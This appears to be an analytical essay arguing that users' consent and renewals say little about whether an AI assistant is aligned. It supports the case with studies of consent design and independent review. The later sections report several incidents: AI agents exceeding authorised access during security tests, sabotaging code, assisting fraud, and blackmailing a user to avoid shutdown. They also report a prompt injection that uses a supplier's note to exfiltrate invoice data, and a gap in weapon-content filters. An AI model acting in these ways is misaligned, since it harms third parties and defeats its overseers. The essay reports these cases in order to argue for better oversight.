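Some users can't refuse AI tools without risking their jobs. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told his engineers to sign up for AI coding tools by the end of the week. He called those who hadn't to a Saturday meeting and fired some who had no good reason for not signing up, according to his own account in Fortune (2025). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *If you want to get promoted, you've got to do the things* that workers at the consulting firm Accenture can lose a promotion or their job for not using AI. AI use doesn't count towards promotion for Accenture staff in 12 European countries, according to Fortune (2026).

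Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, measured how such pressure affects usage figures. A large medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. Many stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. Anyone who judged the assistant by these logs would have greatly overestimated how useful employees found it.

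The company later revised the incentives and lowered the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could estimate the effect by comparing them. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the decline was in repeated or off-task queries. Useful queries hardly changed, and sales staff sold 7% more a month. The mandate did get many more employees to try the assistant, which was one of its aims. Some may have discovered that they liked it, but the researchers couldn't identify them from the query counts.

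A school can put similar pressure on pupils. In 2019, Sweden's data-protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå because a school had used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. Their families had consented, but the authority ruled the consent invalid because pupils depend on their school. The same reasoning would apply if a school asked pupils to let an assistant use their data. Their dependence would also be a good reason to discount high agreement rates as evidence, even if no teacher had threatened anyone.

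### Products that users would rather nobody had

A person may also be free to stop using a product but be worse off for stopping because other people continue. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want in return for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked what the students would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone taking part at their university to deactivate it together. Some students later received real offers based on their answers, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the average results.

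| Arrangement for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user leaves, and others are asked to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves, according to current users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part leaves, with non-users' answers included | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

About 90% of users wanted to be paid to leave the platform by themselves, so nearly all of them would have said yes if a company had asked them to renew. Yet the average user would have paid to remove the platform from campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap: people feel pressure to use something because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. Users who wanted a joint deactivation most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, which 76% of them on Instagram and 40%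 on TikTok gave as their main reason.

Users varied widely around these averages. Only 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on having it on campus, compared with 60% of TikTok users. The TikTok result depends on the question, since only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. Perhaps many would have liked a month's break but not a permanent end. Students are especially exposed to what their friends are doing, so the effect may be weaker among older people.

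Assistants are less social than Instagram, but competition can make a product hard to leave, just as friendship can. A student whose classmates all write their essays with an assistant may use one to avoid falling behind, yet wish that nobody in the class had one. Zhang and Lee (2026), in *The Comparative Trap*, surveyed 396 users of generative AI in China and found that those who compared themselves more with others also tended to report more fear of missing out and more problematic use. These correlations are weak evidence that one causes another.

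Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, show how individually sensible choices about AI could leave everyone worse off. In their mathematical model, people work in pairs and share the results. Each person can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but its output gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on what the old ones produced. In one of their examples, half the population ends up using AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 without AI to 2.25 with it, but nobody can do better by giving it up alone.

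The result depends heavily on the assumption that wider use makes AI worse. So far, models have improved greatly as their use has spread, so the calculation is better read as an example of how a trap could work than as a forecast. In such a trap, even if every user answered a renewal question carefully and truthfully, the answers would not show whether people were better off for having the technology, because each user can decide only about her own use.

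Polls suggest that many people want to avoid AI more completely than cancelling a subscription allows. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. The poll covered all adults, so it doesn't show how many users feel trapped. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 70% of British adults think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI, but also that 42% deliberately limit their use, most often because of concerns about privacy and security. Many people can evidently refuse AI in part, though subscription figures would not reflect this.

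### The protests over GPT-4o

The users who objected to losing GPT-4o seem well placed to give meaningful consent, but OpenAI decided whether they could keep the model. They knew GPT-4o well, could compare it with its successor, and went to some trouble to say which they preferred. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days of removing it in August 2025. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite a second, larger wave of protest.

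OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model, so this figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who had a choice. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. GPT-4o's users were still a small minority, so the protests can't show how most people felt about the model.

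Some observers saw the protests mainly as grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says that research on AI companions supports reading the protests as a reaction to a broken attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Some posts fit this description well. Lai quotes a user who had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another wrote, "I lost my digital friend."

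Other protesters gave reasons that anyone could examine, saying that GPT-5 was less creative, handled complex professional tasks less reliably, or had an unpleasant manner. One person Lai quotes didn't care whether the new model was cleverer, remarking that many clever people are horrible. Lai studied 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, 13% described depending on the model for work, and 6% did both. Most fitted none of the study's categories.

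*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify a much larger set of 61,846 posts, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Many posts counted towards two categories. Of the posts that cited personal support or a shared history of working together, 63% also cited trust or the relationship.

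The protests probably combined judgement and attachment, often in the same person. Someone attached to a model can still be right about it. A novelist may correctly notice that a new model writes worse dialogue and also miss the old one's company. An unlabelled comparison could help separate the two. If she still chose GPT-4o's dialogue without knowing which model had written it, her preference would be for the writing.

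Such a test would establish what she liked, but not whether GPT-4o was good for her. People would probably have protested just as hard to keep a model that helped them as one that had made them dependent, so the strength of the protests is poor evidence of either. Wu quotes a post in which a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. That remark isn't evidence of harm either, but it shows how much a developer's assessment can differ from users' approval.

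The way OpenAI removed the model also mattered. In Lai's sample, posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to rights (28% against 15%). The figure was 52% among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 of these. These people were partly objecting that OpenAI had made the decision without asking them, and they could have objected to that even if GPT-5 had been better in every way.

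### Is it paternalistic to discount what users want?

One protester compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. The complaint has some force, because adults are entitled to form attachments that others find strange, and treating their preferences as symptoms is insulting.

But someone can doubt that a preference is good evidence without interfering with it. If a regulator declines to treat renewals as proof of safety, the people who renewed can still keep the assistant, and their consent still authorises whatever they agreed to. The regulator is not being paternalistic, because paternalism requires restricting a person's choices for her own good.

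By that standard, retiring GPT-4o wasn't clearly paternalistic. OpenAI said it did so because most people had moved to newer models and it wanted to concentrate on those. Shops discontinue products that some customers love, which may be inconsiderate but isn't necessarily paternalistic. An earlier change, from September 2025, is a better example of paternalism. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through, whichever one the user had selected.

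Mill strongly opposed paternalism, but he thought it right to hold back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Switching models for someone in an acute crisis might be justified in the same way, but it is much harder to justify for an ordinary user who enjoys a warm assistant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about a quarter of people with relationship-seeking models showed a pattern of wanting more while liking less. Withdrawing those models from everyone would have restricted about three people without this pattern for each person with it. There is also no evidence that it would have made that person healthier, since the models had no discernible effect on health.

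The objection is weakest against restrictions that people choose for themselves, like the screen-time limits in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. If a person sets a limit in the morning and resents it at night, a company that enforces it is still carrying out one of her own decisions.

Explaining users' preferences away too readily is also a risk. A company that wants to retire an old model has an interest in describing users who object as addicted, and if attachment alone discredited a complaint, the most committed users could never give the company useful information. Some of their claims can be checked without deciding how attached they are. For example, protesters claimed that GPT-4o's successors were colder, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested whether they were.

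## Risks that a user's consent cannot cover

An assistant can create risks for people who never agreed to it. When a woman asks her assistant to help her answer an email from her brother, whatever he wrote about his illness goes to the company that runs the assistant without anyone asking him. The argument from consent assumes that the people who agree to an assistant also bear its risks. Mill's case for letting adults choose depends on the same assumption, because he defended people's freedom to take risks only with their own lives.

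However carefully a user decides whether to renew her subscription to an assistant, her decision can leave out the interests of other people. Suppose an assistant that handles her email is worth $20 a month more to her than it costs, but six of her correspondents each lose privacy and time worth $5 a month. She is right that she is better off, but her correspondents lose $30 in total, which is more than she gains. Her correspondents could also benefit, for example by getting quicker and clearer replies. We can't tell from her renewal whether they gain or lose, because it contains almost no information about them.

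### People who never signed up

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one user but came to involve other people. It identified 118 separate risks. The original studies had evidence from interviews, experiments or system tests for 94 of these risks, and only arguments for the other 24.

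Most of the other people had direct contact with the assistant, for example by sharing an account or receiving messages it had written, but in about a fifth of cases they had none. Someone might be mentioned in the user's files, or be talking near a device that was listening. An agent with access to a user's messages, email and calendar can combine scattered details to infer something sensitive about her friends. Her friends may have been happy for her to know each detail, but none of them agreed to the inference.

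Some people in the studies who shared an account deleted their history or left out sensitive details because a partner or flatmate might read it. What one person had privately typed about a disagreement could also come up later in a confrontation with the other. In a test of long-running agents, someone posing as the user got an agent to broadcast false claims about another person. Even a user who knowingly accepts every risk to herself can't consent to reputational damage on a stranger's behalf.

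Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks and had only proposed one for another 70. Chen and colleagues found no response to the other 16. The proposals for people near a microphone or camera include a visible sign that the device is recording, a request for consent at that moment, and a way to opt out. In practice, guidance for wearable AI may leave it to the wearer to warn people or stop recording in sensitive places. But the wearer benefits from recording, and earlier researchers doubted that wearers do this reliably.

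Asking bystanders for consent can also intrude on their privacy. To respect a refusal, a device has to recognise the person who refused, which may mean storing more information about her. Chen and colleagues warn that tracking whose information is whose could make a system retain more data, and that detecting new arrivals could require more sensing. Some experimental systems avoid this by capturing only their owner's voice, or by cropping images before uploading them. These systems give bystanders no choice, but probably protect them better than a consent process that fails when the wearer forgets to ask.

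The review can't show how common or serious these risks are, because it counts what researchers have written about. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure the benefits to other people, so we can't conclude that assistants do them more harm than good.

### If everyone affected had to approve

One response is that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them, as Hodel and Kotut (2025) argue in *AI Has No Rights*, a position paper from the University of Washington. They think current regulation focuses too much on how AI should behave in general, when the same behaviour can help one person and harm another. They would let the people affected decide, case by case, whether the benefits are worth the risks.

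Under their proposal, the operator of a system would first publish an alignment statement describing the system's purpose, data and energy use, the people it is likely to affect, and the risks and benefits for them. The operator would then seek informed approval from those people, including people who never use the system, and pay them for the effort of understanding it. The approval would expire after a set period. People who could show that a system had affected them without their approval, or in a way they hadn't approved, could file a complaint, which might lead to a fine, changes to the system or a halt.

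Hodel and Kotut illustrate this with a high-school teacher who wants to use a language model to write quizzes, grade essays and help students look things up in class. School administrators and parents, acting for their children, would decide whether to approve. Some parents might ask about copyright or the model's environmental impact, and administrators might insist that the model not talk like a person.

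If every family has to approve the assistant, any one of them can veto it. In a class of 30 students, if each family has a 95% chance of approving, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 approve is 0.95^30, or about 21%. For a year group of 200, it is about one in 28,000, so an assistant that nearly every family wanted would almost never be allowed.

Hodel and Kotut anticipate a parent who rejects a model because of its political values. They suggest the teacher could do without it or add a second model from another company. A second model would help if the parent objects to one company, but not if the parent thinks no machine should grade essays. The teacher could grade that child's essays by hand, but can't easily keep one child out of a lesson where the whole class uses the model, so in that case the parent's refusal would decide for everyone.

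Allowing a veto also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If the assistant would have given 29 students faster feedback, a veto deprives them of it, and nobody has to get their approval for that. Requiring unanimous approval favours the existing arrangement, even if people would never have approved that either.

Hodel and Kotut mention a less strict measure, an approval score, which is the share of affected people who approve. If 28 of the 30 families say yes, the score is 93%. In another of their examples, a model grades some students unfairly because it undervalues indigenous knowledge. If the two families who refused are the ones whose children get lower grades, the score is still 93%. A renewal rate can also stay high when an assistant harms only a few of its users.

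Hodel and Kotut acknowledge that their ideal is "practically infeasible" and offer it as a way to rethink regulation. For large populations, they want social groups to be represented in the approval. This is more practical, but it means some people consent on behalf of others.

Their complaint mechanism looks more workable because it doesn't require everyone to agree beforehand. They suggest that a merely political or aesthetic objection might not justify a complaint, so one parent could not stop the model by complaining about its politics, although she could refuse to approve it on the same grounds. The main difficulty is that people can complain only if they know an AI system affected them. The brother whose email went to an assistant probably doesn't know. A student with an unfair grade may assume she wrote a bad essay, and her school may agree until someone compares her case with similar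 ones elsewhere.

### Harms too rare for one person to see

Users also can't judge harms to themselves that they never meet, as in the earlier example of rare but dangerous advice. If an assistant does something harmful in one conversation out of 1,000, the chance that a user gets through 500 conversations without meeting it is

(1 − 1/1,000)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.61

About 61% of such users would therefore never encounter the harm. This calculation assumes that the harm occurs at random. If it is concentrated among, for example, people who ask about medicines, most other users will never encounter it, however long they use the assistant.

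The table applies the same formula to other frequencies, for a million users with 500 conversations each.

| How often the harm occurs | Users who never meet it | Harmful conversations in total |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 0.7% | 5,000,000 |
| Once in 1,000 | 61% | 500,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 95% | 50,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 99.5% | 5,000 |

A user who has had 500 conversations without a problem has only weak evidence that the assistant never causes a particular harm. If the harm occurs once in 1,000 conversations, she still had a 61% chance of not encountering it. Her experience is therefore about 1.65 times as likely if the assistant never causes the harm, which would raise 80% confidence that it is free of the harm to 87%. At a rate of one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of encountering the harm at least once.

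Renewal figures for all users may not reveal the harm either. At a rate of one in 100,000, about 5,000 of the million users would experience this serious harm. If all of them noticed and cancelled at once, the renewal rate would fall by only half a percentage point, which a small price rise could also cause.

Incident reports are more useful because they describe what happened. Suppose only one in 100 of the people harmed sends a report, so the company has 50 reports. If 40 of them concern the same two medicines, someone reading them together will quickly spot the pattern and can search the company's records for similar conversations. That search would find people who never realised the advice was dangerous, and it would provide the count needed to estimate how often the fault occurs. An individual user could not do any of this, even if she wanted to make an informed choice.

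Pooling records doesn't help if someone searches the wrong ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the company had overlooked and noticed only while assembling material to share with METR.

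Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of tests, training and agents' work. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is about one in 120 million transcripts, far too rare for anyone to discover from personal experience. The search relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by Claude models, so an outside check on the method would be useful.

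### Misbehaviour outside ordinary use

These incidents happened during tests that involved no customers, so a customer would not have seen them even over 120 million conversations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The incidents affected the owners of the systems it entered.

In a more recent case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

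These were hacking exercises, run without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to generally released models. They show that a model's conduct in ordinary conversations is a poor guide to its conduct as an agent with a difficult goal and few restrictions, but not that an assistant would break into a company's network during an ordinary task such as planning a holiday. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures by leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In experiments a year earlier, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

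Suppose two assistants behave identically in every conversation with customers, but one would sabotage its developer's research if it had the chance. Customers would renew both at the same rate, so nobody could distinguish the two by counting renewals. This would be true even if customers had better information about ordinary conversations, were more attentive and were completely free to leave, because they would still see no difference between the assistants.

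The premises of the argument from consent could therefore all be true of customers' own experience of an assistant and still leave open whether it is aligned. Finding out requires examining the model in settings where it might behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to do this for the company's own models. It treats catastrophic harm from misalignment as less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside Anthropic, where models may help to build their successors. If that is right, customers do not see the behaviour that is most important to check.

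Anthropic's report rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, gives the previous rating as "very low". Anthropic's report lists reasons the current rating could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its automatic filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A user who got a forbidden answer through that gap would have had no reason to cancel.

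### METR's review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed whether Anthropic's evidence supported its risk rating. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

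A model that can't do great damage is safe whatever its goals, but this kind of safety disappears as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited limited capabilities when it agreed that an earlier generation of models posed little risk. Users pay for capability, so if the next model is much better at long and difficult tasks, more people will probably renew just as the main reason for METR's reassurance grows weaker.

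The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even someone who had read all 186 pages of the public report would have had too favourable an impression of that monitoring.

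Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has more access, similar to an employee's, and will publish its conclusions. Evaluators see material that the company won't make public because it might help criminals or competitors. In November, METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

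Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning.

Independent experts may not know how to answer the question either. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to pass such tests. So although METR's verdict is much better informed than a million decisions to renew, it is still considerably uncertain.

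### Why medical research requires more than consent

Medical researchers have long needed more than their volunteers' consent. The World Medical Association (WMA) added independent ethics committees to the Declaration of Helsinki in its 1975 revision, according to the WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. Researchers must submit a study to a committee before it begins. They must weigh the predictable risks and burdens against the foreseeable benefits, and may proceed only if the study's importance outweighs the risks to participants. Under the current WMA text, they must also consider how benefits, risks and burdens are distributed. Researchers remain responsible for protecting participants, even those who have consented.

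Emanuel, Wendler and Grady gave an influential defence of this approach in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000). They set out seven requirements for clinical research, including informed consent, scientific validity, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, and independent review. They argued that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for research to be ethical. Research on unconscious patients, for example, can be ethical without their consent under the right conditions. A badly designed study is unethical even if every participant volunteers, because it exposes them to risk without producing useful results.

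"What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?" (2000) gives two reasons for independent review of clinical research. Researchers want to finish studies, publish and keep their funding, and these aims can distort their judgement even when they mean well. The public also needs assurance that it isn't benefiting from the mistreatment of volunteers. Both reasons apply to companies that build AI assistants, which have even more money at stake and whose products affect many people who never volunteered.

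The order of the two checks also matters. A committee approves a trial before patients can join, so a patient doesn't have to detect a reckless study herself. She then decides whether the study suits her own life and aims, which she can judge better than the committee can. If assistants followed the same order, independent reviewers would judge hidden risks and risks to other people before release, and users would then decide whether to accept the remaining risks to themselves.

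METR's arrangement with Anthropic still falls short of the Declaration's standard for ethics committees, which must be able to resist undue influence from researchers and sponsors and may suspend research already under way. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but friendships are harder to exclude in a small field.

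The lack of formal power is the more serious objection, because an honest evaluator could find a danger and still be unable to stop anything. Publication puts some pressure on a company, but it is weaker than a committee's power to suspend a trial, especially when the company can redact the evidence.

Ethics review would have to change to work for AI. A committee can approve a trial's written plan in advance, but AI companies change their assistants every few weeks and run powerful models that they haven't released. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged periodic assessment of a whole company more promising for addressing misalignment than a single check at each model's release. Such assessments would at least cover the internal uses that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

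### Risks people may take for themselves

Requiring outsiders to approve a product can seem disrespectful to the people who want it. Competent adults are allowed to smoke, climb dangerous mountains and refuse life-saving treatment. Some critics of ethics committees say that volunteers should be just as free to join risky research, and that a committee that blocks a study makes their decision for them. An adult who knows that her assistant flatters her, likes it anyway and harms nobody else seems entitled to keep it. The same goes for a writer who would accept more factual errors in return for livelier prose.

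This argument is strong when the user bears the risk herself and understands it, so reviewers should allow more risk of this kind than risk to other people.

A person's right to accept a risk doesn't remove a manufacturer's duty to find out what the risk is. A climber may choose a dangerous route, but the company that made her rope still has to test the rope, and she hasn't agreed to a hidden defect by choosing to climb. Similarly, a user can't knowingly accept a form of misalignment that the AI's developer hasn't detected.

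A user's consent also does not cover risks to other people. A programmer who lets an agent run without permission prompts on his own laptop is risking his own files. If he does the same on a hospital's server, he is risking the records of patients who have never heard of the agent, and he has no right to accept that risk for them.

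## Ways to make consent more informative

A programmer can't accept a risk on behalf of a hospital's patients, however well an agent words its question. But when users bear the risk themselves, the way a provider asks for consent affects how informative their answer is. A design makes consent more informative if it leads more users of a harmful assistant to refuse without leading more users of a good one to do so, which raises the likelihood ratio of each yes.

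| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask rarely, and when something material changes | Users stop reading requests they see often | Someone has to decide what counts as material |
| Check that users understand | Users agree without knowing what they agree to | It takes time, and some people dislike tests |
| Make refusal cheap and partial | Users accept the whole to keep the part they need | The provider has to support several versions |
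| Ask after a break from use | Users renew from habit and can't see life without the assistant | A break interrupts work, and many people won't take one |
| Ask about past outcomes | Users judge how the last conversation felt | Answers arrive late, and many people drop out |
| Record reasons for leaving | People leave for many unrelated reasons | A compulsory form makes leaving harder |
| Have someone other than the provider ask | The provider profits from a yes | An outsider needs money and access to users |

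### Rarer questions and better understanding

Users seem to give rare and important questions more thought, as they do with Claude Code's plans. But a provider that asks too rarely ends up relying on agreements that no longer fit the product. In *The ‘Expiry Problem’ of broad consent for biobank research* (2020), Ploug and Holm argue that broad consent goes out of date as research methods, purposes, types of data and governance change.

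For the same reason, some research participants want researchers to ask for their consent again. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* (Lutomski, Rainey and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups with 36 women from a Dutch breast-screening study. The women wanted to update their consent after a set period, such as ten years, and when researchers added new data or changed the conditions for sharing it. Only about 7% of the women invited took part, so they probably cared more about consent than most.

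A change in an assistant's behaviour can matter as much as a change in its terms. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, a paper on what developers owe their users, Lange (2026) cites an AI companion whose developer altered its behaviour without telling anyone. The share of posts about mental health in the companion's user community then rose roughly fivefold.

A provider that fears refusals has a reason to call every change minor. It could limit its own discretion by publishing beforehand which changes will require new consent. For example, it could promise to ask again if the error rate on medical questions rises by a fifth, or if it finds a new use for people's conversations.

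Asking at the right moment doesn't help if people misunderstand the question. More than three quarters of the people who used Ploug and Holm's phone app said its choices were easy to understand. But half of them spent 32 seconds or less on the page explaining the types of consent, and nobody tested what they had learned from it. Ploug and Holm recommend objective tests in future studies.

A provider could check users' understanding with one question about the fact most likely to surprise them. Excluding everyone who got it wrong would be unfair to people who read slowly or are using a second language. It would be better to let everyone decide whether to consent, and to count separately the decisions of those who answered correctly. Even then, those users may differ from the others in more than their knowledge.

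### Letting people choose how to be asked

Ploug and Holm's meta-consent lets people decide in advance when researchers should ask them. As they described it in *Meta consent* (2015), a person chooses one of four rules:

- Ask me about every project (specific consent).
- Ask me only about projects outside the areas I have accepted (broad consent).
- Use my data without asking (blanket consent).
- Never use my data (blanket refusal).

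She makes this choice separately for each kind of data, such as patient records or tissue, and each kind of research, such as public or commercial. If a project falls into two categories, the stricter choice applies. Someone who gives blanket consent to public research but wants to decide about each use of her genetic data would therefore be asked about a public genetic study. Ploug and Holm suggested that everybody choose when they reach adulthood, perhaps with broad consent as the default for those who don't.

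They hope that people who receive requests only about subjects they care about will answer less routinely. Of the 221 Danes who completed the app, 41% chose to decide every time about patient records and another 41% gave blanket consent. For private commercial research, only 15% gave blanket consent, but just 4% refused outright.

A user of an AI assistant might ask to hear about worsening safety results and new uses of her conversations, but not about new features. She would then face only a few questions, all on topics she had chosen. However, the provider would no longer hear from users who had given blanket consent, and the rest would probably be more cautious than average. Their refusal rate would overstate the share of all users who objected, though a sudden rise in it would still be a useful warning.

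In *The biobank consent debate* (2018), Neil Manson objects that a biobank would bear the burden of running a system for specific consent even if most people chose broad consent, since anyone could change their mind. If 30,000 donors wanted to decide every time, the use of each sample would depend on its donor responding. Manson also denies that biobanks owe donors this choice, just as a biobank doesn't wrong a donor who would like a free laptop by not providing one.

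Ploug and Holm replied in an article with the same main title that this account of the costs was incomplete. Manson still called the model "burdensome and ethically omissible" in *The case against meta-consent* (2020). Ploug and Holm answered in *The ‘Expiry Problem’ of broad consent for biobank research* that a national consent platform would avoid the objections about cost and burden.

Manson's laptop argument is about what biobanks owe donors, not what they could learn from them. Even if a biobank has no duty to offer meta-consent, it might still get better evidence by offering it. The cost objection is weaker for the maker of an assistant, because each user already has an account and the company can already contact them. The larger doubt is whether people would answer the remaining requests more carefully, since no study has sent people these requests to find out.

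Any such system also needs a rule for people who don't respond. In *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data*, Cumyn, Barton and colleagues (2021) discussed the model with 63 people in Quebec, who generally supported it. One woman asked whether she could insist that researchers treat a lack of response as a refusal. Ploug and Holm favour the opposite default, which would record her silence as broad consent.

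Lutomski and colleagues propose a hybrid that relies on silence even more. Participants would sign a broad consent form, then get an email each time researchers used their data, with a link for opting out of that study. This would take little of their attention and let them object to one study without leaving the rest. At the time, Lutomski and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried it, and they expected that just keeping contact details up to date would burden many biobanks.

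Silence could mean approval or an unread message, as with the Australian emails that nobody acted on. A provider could estimate how many objectors stay silent by requiring an answer from a small random sample of users, without taking up everyone else's time. If 1% of users opted out through the link but 12% refused when they had to answer, about eleven in twelve objectors would be staying silent.

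### Prompts that show consequences

Before approving a single action by an agent, the user needs to know what it would bring about. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so even an attentive user might well approve sending the raw data she had forbidden the agent to share.

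The Cumulative Consent Ledger quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and includes one sentence on where the file's contents came from. It doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the restriction. A separate monitor supplies these facts by recording what the agent does, so the user doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The likelihood ratios in the table, calculated from the approval rates, compare safe requests with unsafe ones.

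| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Ratio of a yes | Ratio of a no | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 0.19 | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 0.18 | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 0.19 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts in the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

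Approval was about twice as informative when people saw the ledger instead of the short description. Refusal was about equally informative with every prompt, because people who saw more information refused more requests, both safe and unsafe.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, which contained the same facts. The uncertainty range ran from 19.7 points in the ledger's favour to 3.8 against it, so it remains unproven that arranging the facts this way helps. The ledger also made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

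Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which must have kept people alert. In ordinary work, where nearly every request is safe, they would probably get used to the ledger too. It would also slow them down, since a programmer who spent 33 seconds on each of 200 prompts a day would lose nearly two hours.

A sensible compromise is to let the monitor block clear violations and refer only doubtful cases to the user. In a test without human reviewers, one agent did something unauthorised in 52 of 120 attacks. Blocking every action that the monitor flagged or couldn't assess reduced that to 6, while the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell only from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the cases the monitor can't assess to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. They warn that people might trust a confident but wrong summary, and they haven't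 yet tested whether users would catch one.

### Cheaper and more detailed refusals

A single yes or no can hide strong objections. In Mackenzie's Mission, far more people were willing to share samples with universities than with companies, and one question about "research" would have missed the difference. An assistant's maker could similarly let people keep the assistant while refusing its memory or its access to their email. The maker would then learn which features people distrust, and fewer people would have to accept those features to keep the rest.

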